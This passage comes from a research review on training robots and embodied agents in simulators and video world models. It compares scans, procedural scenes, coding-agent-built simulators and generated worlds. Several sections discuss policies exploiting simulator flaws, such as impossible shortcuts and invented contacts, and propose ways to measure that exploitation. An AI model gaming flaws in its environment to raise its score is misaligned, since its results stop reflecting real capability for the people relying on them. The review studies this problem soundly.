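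The agents were tested in simulation, in scans of real homes. These scans have errors of their own, including holes in walls and missing parts of thin or shiny objects. Agents trained on just 56 MP3D scans did far better in the HM3DSem scans than agents trained in either set of artificial houses. Some of this advantage may come from training in realistic rooms, and some from learning to cope with the flaws of scans, a skill that wouldn't help in an actual home.

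The HSSD agents did better only in places that resembled their training houses. They found the object in 9.6% of episodes in ProcTHOR houses, whereas agents trained on the 10,000 ProcTHOR houses found it in 31.5% of episodes in HSSD houses. The HSSD agents' advantage also mostly disappeared after further training on scans. They then succeeded in 48.2% of episodes, compared with 48.3% for the ProcTHOR agents, though they still took slightly more efficient routes.

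### Scanning the place where the robot will work

An engineer who knows where a robot will work can build training scenes for that place alone. In Phone2Proc, someone scans the building with a phone for about ten minutes. The scan records the walls, doors, windows and large furniture, but no small objects, surface textures or lights. Phone2Proc then generates 1,000 versions of the place, filling in the missing details at random.

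Deitke and colleagues tested this with a LoCoBot in three flats, a conference room and a cafeteria. The robot had only a colour camera and had to find objects such as an apple, a sofa or a television. Every agent started from the same policy, trained on the 10,000 ProcTHOR houses. The researchers trained one agent further on those houses and each of the others on simulated versions of the place where it would be tested. The general agent succeeded in 34.7% of its 75 episodes on the robot. The other agents together succeeded in 70.7% of their 75 and did better in all five places.

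Both kinds of training scene varied, so this comparison shows the value of getting the layout right. Another comparison in the same study tested variety. One flat has a digital copy that took five days to make by hand, and the researchers trained an agent further in this copy alone. It succeeded every time in simulation. In the real flat, it found the object in 11 of 15 episodes, the same number as the agent trained on 1,000 rough versions of the flat.

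The researchers then changed the flat's lighting, moved the target object, rearranged the furniture, added clutter, and had people walk around. The agent trained on varied versions coped with every change, but the one trained on the exact copy did very poorly. It couldn't find a vase that had been moved only 1.5 metres. After the dining furniture was moved, it reported finding the television when it saw a lamp that had stood next to the television in the copy.

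The researchers tested each of these changes in only one episode per agent, so the results are closer to illustrations than measurements. They tested one other change more fully, giving the robot's camera a narrower view than it had in training. Over 15 episodes, the agent trained on varied versions succeeded 67% of the time, and the agent trained on the exact copy succeeded 27% of the time.

This experiment comes close to comparing a faithful simulator with a varied, inaccurate one. The agents trained in each did equally well while the flat matched the copy, but the one trained in the varied simulator did better after the flat changed. The agent trained on the exact copy had previously trained in 10,000 different houses, but it evidently still relied on the details of one flat.

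The rough versions still kept the real walls and the positions of the large furniture, and varied mainly what the scan had missed or what people were likely to move. Jakobi had recommended a similar approach for his small robots, keeping what the task depends on roughly right and varying everything else. The researchers didn't train an agent on varied versions of the exact copy, so the study can't show whether the inaccuracies in the rough versions did any harm.

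Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *EmbodiedSplat*, also scanned the place of deployment with a phone, but used the scan without generating variations. Recording a room took 20 to 30 minutes. They made one 3D model with Polycam, a commercial app, and another with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, blurred blobs of colour. In a university lounge, a wheeled robot called Stretch then had to reach the spot shown in a photograph. The table shows each policy's successes in ten episodes.

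| Earlier training | No lounge scan | Lounge scan from Polycam | Lounge scan from splatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 scans from HM3D | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 134 HSSD houses | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| None | – | 5 | 1 |

Training in the lounge scan helped both agents that had already trained elsewhere. Without the lounge scan, the agent trained on real scans from HM3D did better than the one trained on HSSD houses, which had beaten ProcTHOR in the earlier comparison. The HM3D set was both more realistic and larger than the HSSD set, so either property could explain the difference.

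The two policies in the last row of the table trained only in a single scan of the lounge. Both were nearly perfect in simulation, but on the robot the one trained in Polycam's model succeeded five times and the other once. Chhablani and colleagues think this is because Polycam's model keeps more visual detail from the original photographs. For policies first trained in hundreds of scanned homes, the choice of model made no difference. Broad training may therefore have made the agents less sensitive to the flaws of one scan, but ten episodes per policy are too few to be confident of this.

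After about 400 million training steps on the large HM3D dataset, success was still rising in new HM3D scans but had levelled off or begun to fall in the researchers' own scans. The researchers didn't rearrange the lounge between scanning and testing, so their results concern transfer to a known place and don't show how well the policies would cope with changes to it.

### A rover trained on hard ground and tested on gravel

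*Sim2Dust* compares variety and detail on the same robot, a four-wheeled rover in a hall filled with 20 tonnes of basalt gravel that imitates the lunar surface. The rover had to follow a moving target point around a loop. Twenty-five times a second, the policy received the target's distance, direction and orientation relative to the rover, and set the rover's forward and turning speeds. The policy had no view of the ground. A motion capture system in the hall tracked the rover's position.

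The researchers trained policies in four ways:

1. **Static:** all 512 simulated rovers drove on the same terrain, with fixed physics.
2. **Random physics:** the terrain stayed the same, but quantities such as gravity, sensor noise and delays varied.
3. **Random physics and terrain:** each rover also had its own generated landscape.
4. **Particles:** a policy from the third group trained for another million steps on ground made of millions of simulated grains.

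For each of the first three, they trained five policies and ran the one with the median simulation score on the real rover. The table gives the rover's average distance from the target point and, where available, its average heading error.

| Training | Target at 5 cm/s | Target at 15 cm/s | Target at 25 cm/s | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 3.4 cm, 4.2° | 4.2 cm, 6.8° | 4.4 cm, 7.1° | 17 hours |
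| Random physics | 2.5 cm, 1.6° | 3.3 cm, 2.3° | 4.1 cm, 2.9° | 17 hours |
| Random physics and terrain | 2.3 cm, 1.7° | 3.3 cm, 1.9° | 3.6 cm, 2.3° | 17.5 hours |
| Particles added | 2.2 cm | 3.3 cm | 4.3 cm, 2.6° | 82 hours more |

Random physics brought most of the improvement, cutting the heading error by more than half at every speed. Varied terrain helped mainly at the highest speed, where it reduced the distance from 4.1 to 3.6 centimetres. This effect was small, perhaps partly because the policy couldn't see the terrain and so had little opportunity to memorise a particular landscape.

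The particle simulation reduced the error by a millimetre at the lowest speed and didn't change it at the middle speed. At the highest speed, the error rose from 3.6 to 4.3 centimetres, almost as high as for the static policy. Each training step took more than 90 times as long as before, so the researchers could run only eight simulated rovers at once instead of 512. They suspect that the policy generalized less well because it saw so few landscapes, and add that the particles may not behave realistically at high speed. Training another policy for a million steps on eight hard landscapes would show which explanation is right. If its error also rose, the lack of variety would be the cause.

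The first three simulators all wrongly treated the ground as completely rigid, so the wheels never sank in, even on random terrain. Yet the best policy trained in them stayed within 4 centimetres of the target on real gravel. The rover could probably tolerate the error because it received its position 25 times a second and could correct a slip almost at once, much as the robot arm in an earlier experiment could push a drifting block back on course.

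Another shared error reduced accuracy more. When the researchers gave a policy images from a depth camera, its error at the middle speed was 9.2 centimetres and 6.5 degrees. The simulated depth images were clean, while the real gravel produced noisy images with large gaps. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to this difference, which randomizing the terrain and physics did not correct.

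The learning algorithm mattered more than any of the four kinds of training. All the policies in the table used DreamerV3, which learns its own world model during training. With the same random physics and terrain, three other algorithms had errors of 11 to 15 centimetres.

### Nearly 20,000 scenes built from images

Realistic scans are expensive to make, and even a large collection such as HM3D has only about 1,000 buildings. Artificial houses are easier to produce in large numbers but look less like real ones. In *Image2Sim*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to combine realism with large numbers by turning existing photographs and videos of indoor spaces into 19,936 training scenes. Some of the images came from real buildings and others from artificial ones.

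For each scene, a network converts the images into a 3D cloud of blurred blobs, as in Gaussian splatting. A view of this cloud from a new position has holes wherever the original images don't cover the scene, so a second network fills them with plausible detail. Because the cloud stays fixed while the agent moves, the scene keeps a stable layout, which is hard to achieve when a video model generates the world frame by frame.

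The program also divides the space into small cubes and marks which ones a robot can pass through. It then plans routes, and a language model writes instructions for them, such as a description of the path or a request to find an object. This process produced more than 10 million training examples.

Wang and colleagues trained their agent only in their own simulator, then tested it in Habitat on a standard set of instructions for scanned buildings. Its success rate rose from 46.1% when trained on a small set of human-written instructions to 66.3% when trained on all the generated data. The best earlier system in their comparison, which had trained in Habitat, reached 64.3%.

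The gain can't be credited to the variety of places alone, because the numbers of scenes, routes and instructions all grew together. Training on the same number of examples from 2,000 scenes and from 20,000 would separate these effects. The test buildings also weren't entirely unfamiliar in style, since the training scenes included other buildings from the same collection, Matterport3D.

On a real Stretch robot in a home-like space, the agent followed a described path in 11 of 20 attempts and reached a described goal in 9 of 20. The better of two other systems succeeded in 8 and 5 attempts, respectively. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the systems also differed in their networks and training data.

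The errors in these scenes are partly varied and partly shared. Each set of photographs has different gaps, so the invented details appear in different places. But the same network generates them all, and if it tends to fill dark corners with blank wall, it may do so in thousands of scenes. The scenes also share the same rules of movement, under which the simulated robot can slide along obstacles it touches, as in the Habitat experiments where agents took impossible shortcuts.

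The Image2Sim agent was less likely to learn to exploit this because it copied the planner's routes, which keep away from obstacles, whereas the Habitat agents learned from reward. Wang and colleagues note that their simulator models only movement through a space, not movable objects or detailed contact. That was enough for the Spot robot that trained without physics, but would not be enough to teach a robot to open a drawer.

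### Simulators written and audited by coding agents

Photographs don't help much with simulating tasks such as pouring wine or welding, where someone has to program how liquids and molten metal behave. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave this work to coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. The agents built 25 simulations, including a laboratory, a football pitch and a welding cell.

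One agent researches the activity, writes the simulation and collects evidence that it works, such as videos and physical measurements. Four other agents then check it for realism, dynamics, speed and resistance to exploits. The last tries to break the simulation using only commands a robot could give. The first agent repairs the faults, and the cycle runs three times.

The agent that looked for exploits found a real defect in about three quarters of the simulations. In the football simulation, a robot could push the ball into the turf and the ground would shoot it out at high speed. A policy trained to score goals might well have learned to do this. In a cooking simulation, a bowl could move down past the edge of a counter while its sauce stayed at counter height. Other auditing agents found that a welding arc was joining a bracket that had already moved elsewhere, and that the program did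 not count goals just inside the post.

Each simulation also comes in many variations, which change the positions and appearance of objects and some of the physics. The welding cell has 10,000. But a simulation's variations all run on the same code, so a fault in it can appear in every one. If the turf can launch the ball, moving the ball to a new starting position won't prevent it. An audit can remove such an error from all the variations at once.

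Impossible events are easier to find in an audit than wrong values. Floating sauce is obviously false, but a towel that is slightly too slippery may look normal. The agents reduced this problem by taking some values from published measurements. For example, they compared how fast the simulated wine bottle emptied with measurements of a real one. This improves accuracy, but only if somebody has measured the right thing.

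Aggarwal and Welleck also used one of the simulations to train a policy on two tasks with a gift box, using 1,000 recorded successes spread across variations of the physics. The policy's success rate rose from zero before training to 53%. It was 55% when they tested the policy in the same simulator with new object positions, appearances and physics. They didn't train a comparison policy without variation, and they report no test on a physical robot.

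The same model, Claude Opus 5.5, built the simulations, audited them and judged them against earlier simulators made by people. It preferred the new simulation's physics in 76% of comparisons. Even if the comparisons were blind, the model may make the same mistake about how cloth or liquid behaves in all three roles. The auditors and the judge would then accept the builder's error. Measurements from a real robot, or auditors based on other models, would be a more independent check.

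## Whether worlds generated by video models err in varied or in shared ways

When a coding agent writes a simulator as a program, other agents can read, test and repair it. A video world model is a neural network that has learned from recordings how one image follows another. It generates each new image of a simulated world in response to the embodied agent's actions, without a program that other agents could inspect or repair. A developer can get a new world by typing a new description, so covering a wide range of worlds takes little effort. But the same network generates every world, so its errors may recur in all of them.

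### How a video model draws a world frame by frame

Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, announced a model of this kind called Genie 3 in August 2025. The user writes a prompt, which is a description in words, such as a drone flight through a canyon in Iceland. Genie 3 then draws the scene at 24 frames a second while the user, or an artificial agent, moves around in it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, explain that the model produces each frame from the description, the actions so far and the frames it has already drawn. In simplified notation,

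x_{t+1} = G(w, x₁, …, x_t, a₁, …, a_t),

where G is the network, w is the prompt, and x_t and a_t are the frame and the action at step t.

A conventional simulator stores the position of every wall, but Genie 3 has no explicit 3D model, so a wall stays in place only if the network keeps redrawing it there. If the user turns away from a building and then back, the network has to recover it from earlier frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that this visual memory extends as far back as a minute and that the worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes.

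They also note that generating a video frame by frame is harder than generating it all at once because inaccuracies tend to accumulate. A mistake in one frame becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose the network shifts a wall by 0.1 millimetres in every frame. After a minute, or 1,440 frames, the wall typically ends up about 4 millimetres from where it started if the direction of each shift is random, but 14 centimetres away if the direction is always the same. A small consistent error can therefore do much more damage than a random one of the same size.

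Parker-Holder and Fruchter list other limits. Agents can perform only a narrow range of actions directly. The model can't yet accurately portray complex interactions between several independent agents or reproduce a real place exactly. Legible text often appears only if the prompt supplies it, and a session lasts a few minutes. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, the model's product page, also lists the limits on real places, text and duration.

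The narrow range of actions matters most for robots that handle objects. *BWM* (2026), which presents a video model for robot arms, points out that the commands in models like Genie 3 mainly move the viewpoint or change the whole scene. An arm needs precise commands, each matched to a moment in the video.

The developers of such models argue for them on the grounds that they can generate many varied worlds. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that world models allow training in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". They also expect agents to learn to handle unexpected situations better because users can change a world while an agent is in it, for instance by altering the weather or adding an object.

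### Which errors change with the prompt

This is an argument for coverage. Parker-Holder and Fruchter don't claim that the models' errors help agents. The idea that errors differ enough between generated worlds to stop an agent from relying on any particular error is an inference from Jakobi's work on evolved robots, and it holds only if new prompts produce new errors.

The errors in worlds generated by a video model have a shared part and a part that varies, as they do in ensembles of learned models. In an ensemble, the variation comes from differences between networks, but a video model is a single network, so the variation has to come from the prompt, or from chance if the model samples its frames randomly.

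A video model prompted to generate a thousand kitchens has to fill in whatever the prompts leave out, such as what is behind a cupboard door. It may fill in something implausible, but probably not the same thing in every kitchen, so a robot can't rely on it. But if the model has wrongly learned that cups start to slide just before a hand touches them, that error could appear in many of the kitchens, however differently the prompts describe them, because it concerns hands and cups in general.

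Some errors would be partly varied and partly shared. A network might judge how slippery a floor is from its appearance, and make tiles too slippery and give carpet too much grip. A robot that trained on both would meet errors in both directions. But every tiled floor would still be too slippery, and a robot with a camera could learn to treat tiles as more slippery than they are.

Jakobi required that the different versions of an error have nothing in common, which is hard to ensure when one network produces them all. Sampling frames with more randomness, as the Doom experiment did by raising the temperature, can make some tricks unreliable without changing what the network has learned. Finding out how much of the error is shared requires checking whether the right things happen when a robot acts, because this can't be judged from how the worlds look.

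### Six robot-arm models with similar faults

In *WorldSimProbe*, Co, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran such checks on six open-source video models, which did not include Genie 3. Each model predicts what a camera facing a robot arm will show after a given series of commands. The researchers used three conventional physics simulators in place of reality so that they could run the same commands in the video model and in the "real" scene. They trained each video model separately on the standard recordings from each simulator.

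They asked two things of a model: the arm should move as commanded, and objects should respond only to what the arm actually does. Five tests, with 18,608 cases in all, covered these requirements:

1. Change a successful series of commands slightly, by two different amounts, and check whether the video changes in proportion.
2. Take the commands from one task and replay them in the scene of another.
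3. Use commands from different sources, including five human operators and a policy at an early and a late stage of training.
4. Arrange the scene or the commands so that the arm can't make contact with an object, and check whether the object stays still.
5. Have the arm push, pull, drag, rotate, shake, tap, knock over or drop an object, and check whether the video shows that motion.

Each model generated three videos per case from different random starting points, and the researchers averaged the scores.

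All six models moved the arm less accurately as the commands became more unusual for the scene. They also scored 10.8 to 16.1 points lower, on a scale of 100, with commands from the early policy than from the late one. This is a problem in a simulator for reinforcement learning, where a policy starts out clumsy and has to try unusual actions to learn.

The errors in contact were more one-sided. Before designing the fourth test, Co and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a model got contact wrong. In all 50, an object responded to a contact that should not have happened, and no object failed to respond to a real one. The full test prevented contact in three ways, and the table gives the percentage of cases that a model passed.

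| How the researchers prevented contact | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a second object clear of the arm | 75.0 | 70.3 to 83.3 |
| Moving the target out of the arm's path | 54.5 | 43.4 to 63.9 |
| Keeping the gripper open | 38.6 | 23.0 to 56.1 |

With the gripper open, the arm makes its usual movements but can't hold anything. The models often showed the object moving anyway. (A model also failed a case if its arm barely moved, so the failures are not all invented contacts.)

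In the fifth test, the type of motion mattered more than the choice of model. Even the worst model got tapping right in 40.8% of cases, while the best got shaking right in 1.2% and knocking over in 7.9%. Averaged over the eight motions, all six models scored between 17.7% and 21.8%. A vision-language model graded the videos, and human judges agreed with it 93% to 95% of the time.

A plausible explanation is that in recordings of successful demonstrations, an arm that reaches for a cup nearly always picks it up. A network can learn from this that cups rise when arms do, without learning that the fingers have to close. Kim (2026) states more generally, in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, that a model that learns only to predict recorded events may learn which events go together, but not what would follow from a different action.

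These results suggest that much of the error in contact comes from the models and would persist with a new prompt. But the six models learned from the same recordings, so their shared errors may reflect gaps in that data rather than a flaw common to all video models. The errors also vary somewhat between worlds, since a fault that appears in, say, 60% of cases is absent from the rest.

An agent can still benefit from exploiting a partial fault, especially early in training, when a proper grasp may almost never succeed. Co and colleagues' scores don't show in how many scenes an agent could benefit from leaving its gripper open. Their test counted any shift of more than 10 pixels in a 256-pixel-wide image as a failure, and a shift barely over that threshold might not help with any task.

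### Errors that lean towards success

To protect a policy, varied errors should fall on both sides of the truth, but in several tests the errors of video models fell on only one. Co and colleagues made an arm's commands progressively less accurate as it stacked one cube on another. In the physics simulator, the stacking failed once the commands were off by 0.05. One video model, LingBot-VA, didn't show persistent failure until the error reached 0.374, and another, Cosmos-3-Nano, until it reached 1.78, more than 35 times the simulator's limit. Because both models let inaccurate commands succeed, training in either would do little to make a policy precise.

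*BWM* also reports that video models overestimate how often a policy succeeds. Its developers ran one fixed policy 25 times on each of six tasks, both on a physical robot and inside several video models. The policy succeeded in 50.67% of attempts on the robot, compared with 78.00% to 92.67% inside three earlier models. Inside the developers' own model, it succeeded in 87.33% of attempts when that model was trained only on successful attempts. The developers then added failed attempts to the training recordings.

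| Task | Success on the robot | In BWM, successes only | In BWM, failures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 64% | 100% | 88% |
| Opening a drawer | 56% | 80% | 80% |
| Stacking cups | 52% | 64% | 44% |
| Pushing a ball to a target | 32% | 96% | 36% |
| Pushing a block off a platform | 64% | 100% | 80% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 36% | 84% | 24% |

Training the model on examples of failure reduced its average error per task from 36.67 to 14.67 percentage points. Its predictions had been too optimistic for all six tasks, and afterwards they were too pessimistic for two. More scenes generated by the first version of the model would probably have been too optimistic as well.

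The policy in this test was not trained in the model, so it could not learn to exploit the model's optimistic errors. Training in the model could teach a policy to exploit them, which would inflate its scores at least as much as in this test.

### Copying demonstrations made inside a model

Most of the robot results from video models so far come from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations. The video model supplies the images, but a person or an existing program chooses the actions. Because the policy is trained to match the demonstrations rather than to score well in the model, it doesn't search for the model's errors. The Image2Sim agent didn't either when it copied a planner's routes.

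In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a small video model for each of several tasks with a two-armed robot, such as putting a mug on a plate or threading a rope through clips. For each real task, they spent around six hours recording about 600 episodes of a person moving the robot about. An operator could then steer the simulated arms in real time at 15 frames a second and record demonstrations without a robot. The researchers say the video stays stable for more than ten minutes.

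Policies were trained on 100 demonstrations per task, either all real or all generated, and compared by average task score. Diffusion Policy, a common type of policy, scored 90.3% with real demonstrations and 87.9% with generated ones. Another type, ACT, scored 73.6% with real demonstrations and 76.2% with generated ones. A third, π0.5, did clearly better with real demonstrations, scoring 88.8% against 73.1%. Each real-world score comes from only ten trials per task, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

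These comparisons show that generated demonstrations can be nearly as useful as the same number of real ones. They don't show a saving in robot time at this scale, because training the video model took six times as many real episodes as there were demonstrations. The saving would come from recording many more demonstrations in the trained model.

BWM is a general video model adapted to a robot arm. For each of the six tasks in the table, its developers trained one policy on 50 real demonstrations and another on those 50 plus 40 generated by BWM. Adding the generated demonstrations raised average success on the robot from 50.67% to 71.00%. With generated demonstrations from three other video models, average success was between 46.67% and 53.33%, so poor generated data can cancel the benefit of having more data. (One of the success rates behind the 71% average, 58%, can't be exact because it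 is impossible in 25 trials.) The study didn't test policies trained with 40 more real demonstrations, so it doesn't show how close the generated ones come to being as useful as real ones.

*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) presents the third simulator, which predicts a cloud of coloured points in space and renders images from it. This avoids one weakness of video, because the images agree from every camera angle, including that of a camera on the robot's wrist. The model also predicts what touch sensors on the fingers would register. The researchers trained four types of policy on 100 real or 100 generated demonstrations of three tasks: assembling parts, folding cloth and pushing a T-shaped block. They describe the success rates on the robot as comparable. In the assembly task, policies with generated touch data did substantially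 better than policies with real images but no sense of touch.

To deal with accumulating errors, the developers of all three simulators added random noise to the earlier steps that the network receives in training. The network thus learns to predict the next step correctly from a slightly wrong history. This resembles domain randomization, except that the simulator, rather than the agent, learns to withstand errors.

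The operators also stayed close to the recorded data. Wang, Syed and colleagues restricted some of the robot's movements, for example by keeping the arms in a single plane for one pushing task. Wang, Chou and colleagues warn visitors to their online demonstration that the cloth will look strange if they move the arms to positions outside the training data. A person can back away when the cloth behaves strangely, but training for reward doesn't teach a policy to do so unless the strange behaviour lowers its reward.

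Copying doesn't remove shared errors altogether. If a model lets a careless grasp succeed, the operator may record careless grasps without noticing, and the policy will copy them. Co and colleagues looked for such effects in a smaller experiment. They gave the six video models the same starting images and commands for one task, trained a policy on each model's videos, and tested the policies under usual and unfamiliar conditions.

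| Model that generated the training data | Success, usual conditions | Success, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89% | 53% |
| Ctrl-World | 83% | 53% |
| IRASim | 86% | 40% |
| BWM | 86% | 34% |
| DreamDojo | 81% | 22% |
| Cosmos-3-Nano | 78% | 21% |

Under the usual conditions, the policies' success rates differed by at most 11 points. Under unfamiliar ones, the best policies succeeded two and a half times as often as the worst. Co and colleagues had also measured how accurately three of the models, Ctrl-World, BWM and Cosmos-3-Nano, rendered unusual movements in this task. Among these three, policies trained with the more accurate models succeeded more often under unfamiliar conditions.

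This is one of the few experiments that change a simulator's accuracy without changing its coverage, and the more accurate simulators produced more robust policies. It covers a single task, and a physics simulator again stood in for reality. Every policy in the table learned from generated videos, so the figures rank the video models but don't show how much performance was lost compared with training on accurate recordings.

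BWM's fairly low rank here is also surprising given its developers' results, in which it beat Ctrl-World on all six robot tasks. The two groups trained the models differently and on different data. As with conventional simulators, a model's usefulness evidently depends on how well its developers have fitted it to the task and the robot.

### Learning by trial and error in generated worlds

Reinforcement learning tends to exploit a model's errors more than copying does. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an agent inside a world model that had learned from a fixed set of recordings. Their method, IMAC, draws on unsupervised environment design, a family of methods in which a program selects or builds training worlds to suit the agent's current abilities. IMAC selects generated worlds from which the agent can still learn, and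 changes the selection as the agent improves.

The researchers tested the agent in procedurally generated environments that it had not seen in training. They report strong transfer, although the agent had trained only inside the model and the recordings covered a narrower range than the tests. This is direct evidence that an agent can learn by trial and error in a single model's worlds without the errors those worlds share ruining the result. However, the tests used computer-generated tasks, not physical ones where a robot has to handle friction and contact correctly.

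The choice of worlds could make the agent more or less likely to exploit the model's errors. If the program drops worlds in which the agent already succeeds every time, it will also drop those in which an easy trick always works. But a program that favours worlds where the agent's score is still rising could favour those where the agent has just discovered an error. Comparing IMAC's selection with random selection, on a model with known faults, would show which effect is larger.

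DeepMind has tested SIMA, its agent that follows instructions in 3D virtual worlds, in worlds generated by Genie 3. In the first trials, researchers gave SIMA goals, which it pursued by sending navigation commands to Genie 3. Genie 3 received the commands but not the goals, so it couldn't simply generate the outcome SIMA was meant to reach. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that a later version of the agent can act in new, photorealistic Genie 3 worlds and improve there using only self-generated experience. The paper presents this as a possible route to robots that work in the physical world.

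Improvement inside Genie 3 worlds is weak evidence for that last step, because the same tricks may work in a new world from the same model. The risk is probably smaller for an agent that only navigates, since it can hardly exploit the errors in simulated contact that *WorldSimProbe* found. It might still learn to exploit faults in the model's memory, for example if an obstacle vanished once the agent had looked away for long enough.

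### A test for exploitable errors

Kim proposes an experiment to measure the problem directly. Researchers would train one group of agents entirely inside generated worlds and another entirely inside models like those of 2018 to 2021, which predict a compact summary of the situation and are not designed to produce attractive video. Both groups would get the same amount of computing power and would then be run in the real world or in a high-fidelity simulator. The researchers would record how much the policies improved, how well they transferred, how consistent the generated physics was, and an "exploitable-model-error rate".

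Kim predicts that agents will exploit the generator's flaws, such as images that degrade over time and impossible physics near complicated contacts, and that these exploits will fail in the real world. If so, the models that produce the best-looking videos would not necessarily train the best agents. Kim says the distinction between looking right and being useful for action would not hold if a generator with excellent images but no explicit model of dynamics improved policies as much as a generator that has one.

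Researchers could compute such a rate by replaying an agent's successes in an accurate simulator, with the same commands and starting scenes. Suppose a policy succeeds 80 times inside the video model, and 30 of those successes, or 37.5%, fail on replay. Not all of these failures would be exploits, because small differences add up in any long replay. A fair baseline would be how often successes fail on replay when people steer the robot in the same video model and are only trying to do the task. If 15% of their successes fail, the remaining 22.5 percentage points roughly measure exploitation.

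To find out whether the errors vary, the researchers could train one group of policies on a single prompt and others on ten, a hundred and a thousand, giving each group the same total practice. If the harmful errors change with the prompt, the rate should fall towards the human baseline as the number of prompts grows. If they come from the network itself, the rate should level off above that baseline.

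A last group could train in worlds from several different video models. Errors specific to one network would then vary, but using more models may help less than expected because some errors are shared. In *WorldSimProbe*, models with different designs let objects move along with an open gripper, and almost none could show an arm shaking something.
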